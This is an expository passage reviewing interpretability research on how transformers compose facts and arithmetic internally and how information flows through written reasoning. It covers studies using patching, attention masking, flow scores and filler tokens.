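A model can also answer an unseen combination without first computing the bridge entity. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained models on first-hop facts (a → b) and second-hop facts (b → c) but no two-hop examples, so every two-hop question (a → c) was new. The models failed these questions until the researchers added examples in which the model repeats the bridge entity (b → b), which they call the identity bridge.

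Lin and colleagues used patching to find out what these examples changed. They took the vector from which a GPT-2 model predicts b in a first-hop fact and inserted it in place of b in a second-hop fact. In the cases that the two-hop test required, the model could produce c from this vector only with the identity bridge. This supports Balesni and colleagues' suspicion that a model may treat an entity differently as an output than as an input.

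The surprise is that a model with a single layer and fixed, uniform attention also succeeded. It can't look up one fact after another, because it only adds the embeddings of the tokens and multiplies the sum by an output matrix:

scores = (E(a) + E(r1) + E(r2)) W

Here E(a) is the embedding of the first entity, E(r1) and E(r2) are the embeddings of the relations, and W is the output matrix. Each token therefore contributes a fixed set of scores. The following contributions are invented.

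| Token | Matching bridge entity b | Matching answer c | Another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entity a | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| First relation | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Second relation | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The model picks the correct answer, *c*, only because *a* slightly raises its score, even though no training example contained both *a* and *c*. Lin and colleagues show that training favours solutions in which related entities share structure. The identity bridge and the second-hop facts make *b* promote both *b* and *c*, and the first-hop facts make *a* promote *b*. The simplest solution then also makes *a* promote *c*, though less strongly than *b* does. Without the identity bridge, *a* gives all the answers about the same score, so the model does not favour *c*.

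Lin and colleagues call this a shortcut because the model links a directly to c. The shortcut has the same weakness as any purely additive account of recall. If a has several bridge entities, one for each first relation, a fixed set of scores can't select the right answer for every relation. Accuracy fell as the number of first relations rose from one to nine, in the one-layer model and in larger transformers built like GPT-2, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma. The similar decline suggests that the larger models partly use the same shortcut, although they could also be failing at a step-by-step method.

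This weakens the assumption that direct retrieval can't extend to combinations absent from training. When Llama learns that Nadia's favourite language is Scala, training may make "Nadia" promote some of what "Scala" already promotes, including "Martin Odersky". Lin and colleagues report that correct two-hop answers in fine-tuned language models also coincided with a direct association between the first entity and the answer. Balesni and colleagues' success still shows that the model combined two separately learned facts, but it might have partly combined them during fine-tuning, before anyone asked the question. The patching experiments by Ye's and Yao's groups are better evidence of a step-by-step route, because their models' answers changed when the bridge entity did.

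## Information flow in arithmetic and written reasoning

To complete "42 + 20 - 15 =", a model can add 42 and 20 and then subtract 15 from 62. The number 62 does not appear in the prompt, so it plays the same role as a bridge entity. Memorised answers are less of a concern than with facts, because numbers from 0 to 100 give about a million three-number problems of each type. In a written solution, the model can write 62 and attend to it later, so information can also move between positions through the generated text.

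### Mental arithmetic

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested how much computation they could remove from Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, before it failed at such problems. The model has 32 layers, which they number from 0, and it has a single token for each number in the prompts. They restricted it in three stages:

1. In the first layers, no position receives information about the numbers at other positions.
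2. In the next few layers, the last position can attend to all earlier positions. The others can attend only to themselves and the first token.
3. In the remaining layers, the last position can also attend only to itself and the first token.

For the first stage, they replaced the vector at each position t with an average:

new x(t) = mean of x(t) over prompts with the same token at t and random numbers elsewhere

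At the position of "20", this average still represents the number 20 and the fact that the prompt is a calculation, but contains no information about 42. The researchers measured faithfulness, the share of the full model's correct answers that the restricted model also gives.

For problems of the form A + B + C, the first stage could cover layers 0 to 14, but extending it by one more layer made faithfulness drop sharply. The second stage needed only layers 15 and 16, and the restricted model kept 99.5% of the correct answers. The last position therefore does not need access to the operands until halfway through the network, but it does need access in both layers 15 and 16.

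Mamidanna and colleagues also blocked the last position's attention to the other tokens in one layer of the otherwise intact model. Doing this in layer 15 caused a large drop in accuracy on every type of problem, and doing it in layer 16 caused one on all but two types. In the restricted model, they removed 59 of the 64 attention heads in these two layers, and accuracy on A + B + C was still 95.5%. Three of the five remaining heads each attended mainly to a different operand.

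Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found nearly the same boundary with other methods. Yan copied the last position's vector from one three-digit addition into another. Copying at any layer up to 16 never transferred the first problem's answer, but copying at layer 17 or later always did. Setting all attention outputs to zero from layer 17 on reduced accuracy to about zero, while doing so from layer 18 on left it at 99.9% or higher. Yan names layer 16 as the boundary, but these figures show that the model still needs attention in layer 17. Yan counts layers from 1, so this is the layer that Mamidanna and colleagues call 16.

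### Steps at the last position

Biran and colleagues often decoded a bridge entity at the end of the first hop, before the last position. In arithmetic, the model does not need an equivalent step, such as computing A + B at the position of B. But it may still compute the answer in two steps at the last position, once all the operands are available there. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) reports that the logit lens ranked the intermediate result of a two-step calculation first on 2,799 of 4,401 prompts. The intermediate result ranked first only after an MLP layer, though decoding alone doesn't show that the model used it.

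In the same study, removing attention in layer 0 alone led to wrong answers in 95.7% of cases. This need not conflict with a model that can keep the operands apart for 15 layers, because deleting an attention output also removes general information about the prompt, which Mamidanna and colleagues' averages preserve. They tried four cruder replacements, such as copying the original embeddings past the first 15 layers, and faithfulness fell to zero each time, so the early layers are necessary even though they don't have to combine the numbers.

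The narrow transfer also works only for certain prompts. The restricted model kept all the correct answers to "The sum of A and B is", but only 0.5% when the prompt described John's and Jane's cookies and asked for the total, although the full model solved 99.8% of these word problems. Short Python programs gave a similar result. Faithfulness was 71% for multiplication and only 50% in Llama-3.1-8B. Two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, needed seven or eight transfer layers and kept between 44% and 79% of their correct answers.

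An experiment on another older model, GPT-NeoX-20B from 2022, shows that decoding alone can mislead about when information starts to affect the answer. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) used the logit lens at the last position after each attention layer and found a reliable "+" only at layer 37 of 44. But when they replaced the attention output at layer 14 with one from a subtraction prompt, the probability of the correct sum fell by more than 30%, so information about the operator was affecting the answer long before the lens could decode the symbol.

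### Blocking attention to one sentence

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences as the unit of analysis because a written solution may contain thousands of tokens. The study examined one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten difficult maths problems, all written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

For each sentence i, they blocked all later tokens from attending to it, in every layer and head. They then measured the change at each later sentence j:

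effect of i on j = mean over the tokens of j of log D(p, p′)

p and p′ are the model's next-token distributions without and with the block, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger when two distributions differ more. The written text stays the same. If sentence 33 repeats a number from sentence 32, the model can still use the number from sentence 33 when predicting later sentences, even with sentence 32 blocked. The measure therefore captures a sentence's direct influence, apart from what the later text already contains.

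To check the blocking results, Bogdan and colleagues also measured influence without changing the model's attention. They resampled the text 100 times from the start of a sentence and compared the continuations that began with a different idea against continuations that kept the original sentence. The two measures had an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial because resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects. The correlation is still weak support for any individual link in the blocking results.

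In the main example, the model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies the five digits by four and gets 20. At sentence 12 it decides to check this, and at sentence 13 it starts converting the number to decimal. The conversion gives 419,430, which has 19 binary digits.

Blocking revealed strong links from sentence 12 to sentence 43, which states that the answers disagree, and to sentence 66, which contains the explanation that leading zeros don't count. The sentence that states 419,430 was linked to two later sentences that verify it. These links are consistent with self-correction, but they come from a single solution, and Bogdan and colleagues interpreted them after seeing the results. They also acknowledge that blocking a sentence gives the model unusual inputs.

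In resampling, by contrast, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the final answer more than sentences that did a calculation. An essential calculation can still score low because the model would write much the same calculation in any continuation that follows the same plan.

### High-flow tokens

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, score individual tokens by tracing attention from the question to the answer. Let W(i, k) be the attention from a later token k to an earlier token i, averaged over heads and layers. They first calculate how strongly each token connects to the answer, directly or through others:

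h(i) = sum over later k of W(i, k) h(k)

The calculation starts with h = 1 at an artificial end point connected to every answer token. The share of token i's flow that goes to token k is then

W′(i, k) = W(i, k) h(k) / h(i)

In an invented example, a token has a connection of 0.6 to a token with h = 0.05 and a connection of 0.2 to a token with h = 0.5. The products are 0.03 and 0.10, so the weaker connection receives 77% of the flow because the token it reaches leads more strongly to the answer. Finally, the method divides one unit of flow equally among the question tokens and passes it forward according to these shares. A large part of this unit passes through a high-flow token.

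Dong and colleagues tested the score with Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. They masked attention to 20% of the tokens so these tokens could not pass information forward, then had the model generate the solution again.

| Masked tokens | Answer changed | Correctness reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-flow 20% | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random 20% | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest-flow 20% | 14.9% | 0.5% |

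The score helps predict where masking will change the answer. But masking random tokens also changed nearly 30% of answers, so part of the effect is general disruption. In about two-thirds of the cases where masking high-flow tokens changed the answer, it didn't change whether the answer was correct. In most of these cases, the model presumably replaced one wrong answer with another.

Most high-flow tokens are punctuation marks, line breaks, operators and repeated variable names, while nouns and verbs tend to have low flow. Dong and colleagues conclude that high-flow tokens are central to the reasoning and that low-flow tokens mainly keep the text fluent. A simpler explanation for the punctuation is that a full stop can attend to the whole sentence before it, so its vector can collect the sentence's result for later tokens to use. The calculation may have happened at the numbers, in which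 case masking the full stop would damage the answer even though the model did no reasoning at that position.

The random tokens in the comparison also differ in type from the high-flow tokens. Masking high-flow punctuation in one test and an equal amount of low-flow punctuation in another would show whether flow matters beyond the general role of punctuation.

Dong and colleagues developed the score for reinforcement learning and gave high-flow tokens 1.5 times the usual weight. This raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on five maths benchmarks from 37.1% to 39.4%. Applying the extra weight only to high-flow delimiters gave 38.8%, compared with 37.6% for high-flow content words. Applying the training signal at delimiters seems to be useful, but they could be useful for this without being reasoning steps.

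### Attention weight and causal importance

The flow score is based on attention weights, which don't capture the content of the value vectors or the computations in the MLP layers. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether giving tokens more attention makes them more useful. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every layer and head of four small models. At the highest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%.

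The intervention did not significantly improve GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B. It helped OPT-1.3B at short distances and hurt it at longer ones, for a net effect near zero. It seemed to hurt Llama-3.2-3B, but that result comes from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words and punctuation contribute through what their vectors contain, not through how much attention they receive.

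Their evidence does not fully support this conclusion. They confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions away. They report the outcome as a change in "degradation", their term for the decline of attention with distance, and describe no separate measure of the model's predictions.

They also argue that the decline of attention doesn't predict how well models retrieve facts from a prompt. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three distractors in 84.0% of trials, compared with 58.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. But attention also declined less in OPT-1.3B, so we would expect this result if attention did matter. A better argument is that both models became more accurate at longer distances, where attention is lower, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

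Even a clear null result would apply only to a uniform increase across all heads. Ortu and colleagues changed many of GPT-2 small's answers by strengthening the attention of just two heads. An attention weight can matter a lot in a particular head, but averaging over many heads gives little information about which weights matter.

### Masking filler tokens

Some models answer more accurately when a fixed, meaningless sequence, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, comes between the question and the answer. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, used attention masks to investigate which information flow produces this benefit. They gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 four-digit multiplication problems with about 100 filler tokens each. One mask blocked the filler from attending to the solved examples in the prompt, and the other blocked it from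 attending to anything before it, including the question.

Neither mask removed the benefit, and Baherwani and colleagues report that accuracy changed by no more than 1% to 2%. Without solved examples, counting filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%, and accuracy was still 60.7% when the filler could not attend to the question, so the filler positions can't have been carrying out any of the multiplication in this case. The filler may instead have changed how attention was distributed or where the answer stood in the sequence.

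With ten solved examples, the filler in the main test made the correct answer more probable but didn't improve accuracy. Blocking the filler from the examples barely changed the gain in probability.

Baherwani and colleagues then stopped the filler tokens from attending to one region of the prompt at a time. Accuracy fell most, by 2.7 percentage points, when counting tokens could no longer attend to each other. But accuracy with unmasked counting filler varied between 47.2% and 50.8% in the same tests, so a drop this small may be noise. No single attention route accounted for the filler's benefit, and the results differed between types of filler.

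### Sparse and diffuse maps

These diffuse results are compatible with the narrow transfer in arithmetic, partly because the tasks differ. In "42 + 20 - 15 =", each operand occurs once, and the model must combine all three before it produces the next token. A few heads can carry the operands, and nothing else in the prompt can replace those operands because the filler is the same for every problem. In a long solution, the model may repeat a result several times, and it can use that result in another pass through the layers with each new token.

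The experiments also test different things. Mamidanna and colleagues looked for a small set of connections that is sufficient, while the filler-mask experiments tested whether particular connections are necessary. A model with redundant routes can therefore look sparse in the first kind of test and diffuse in the second.
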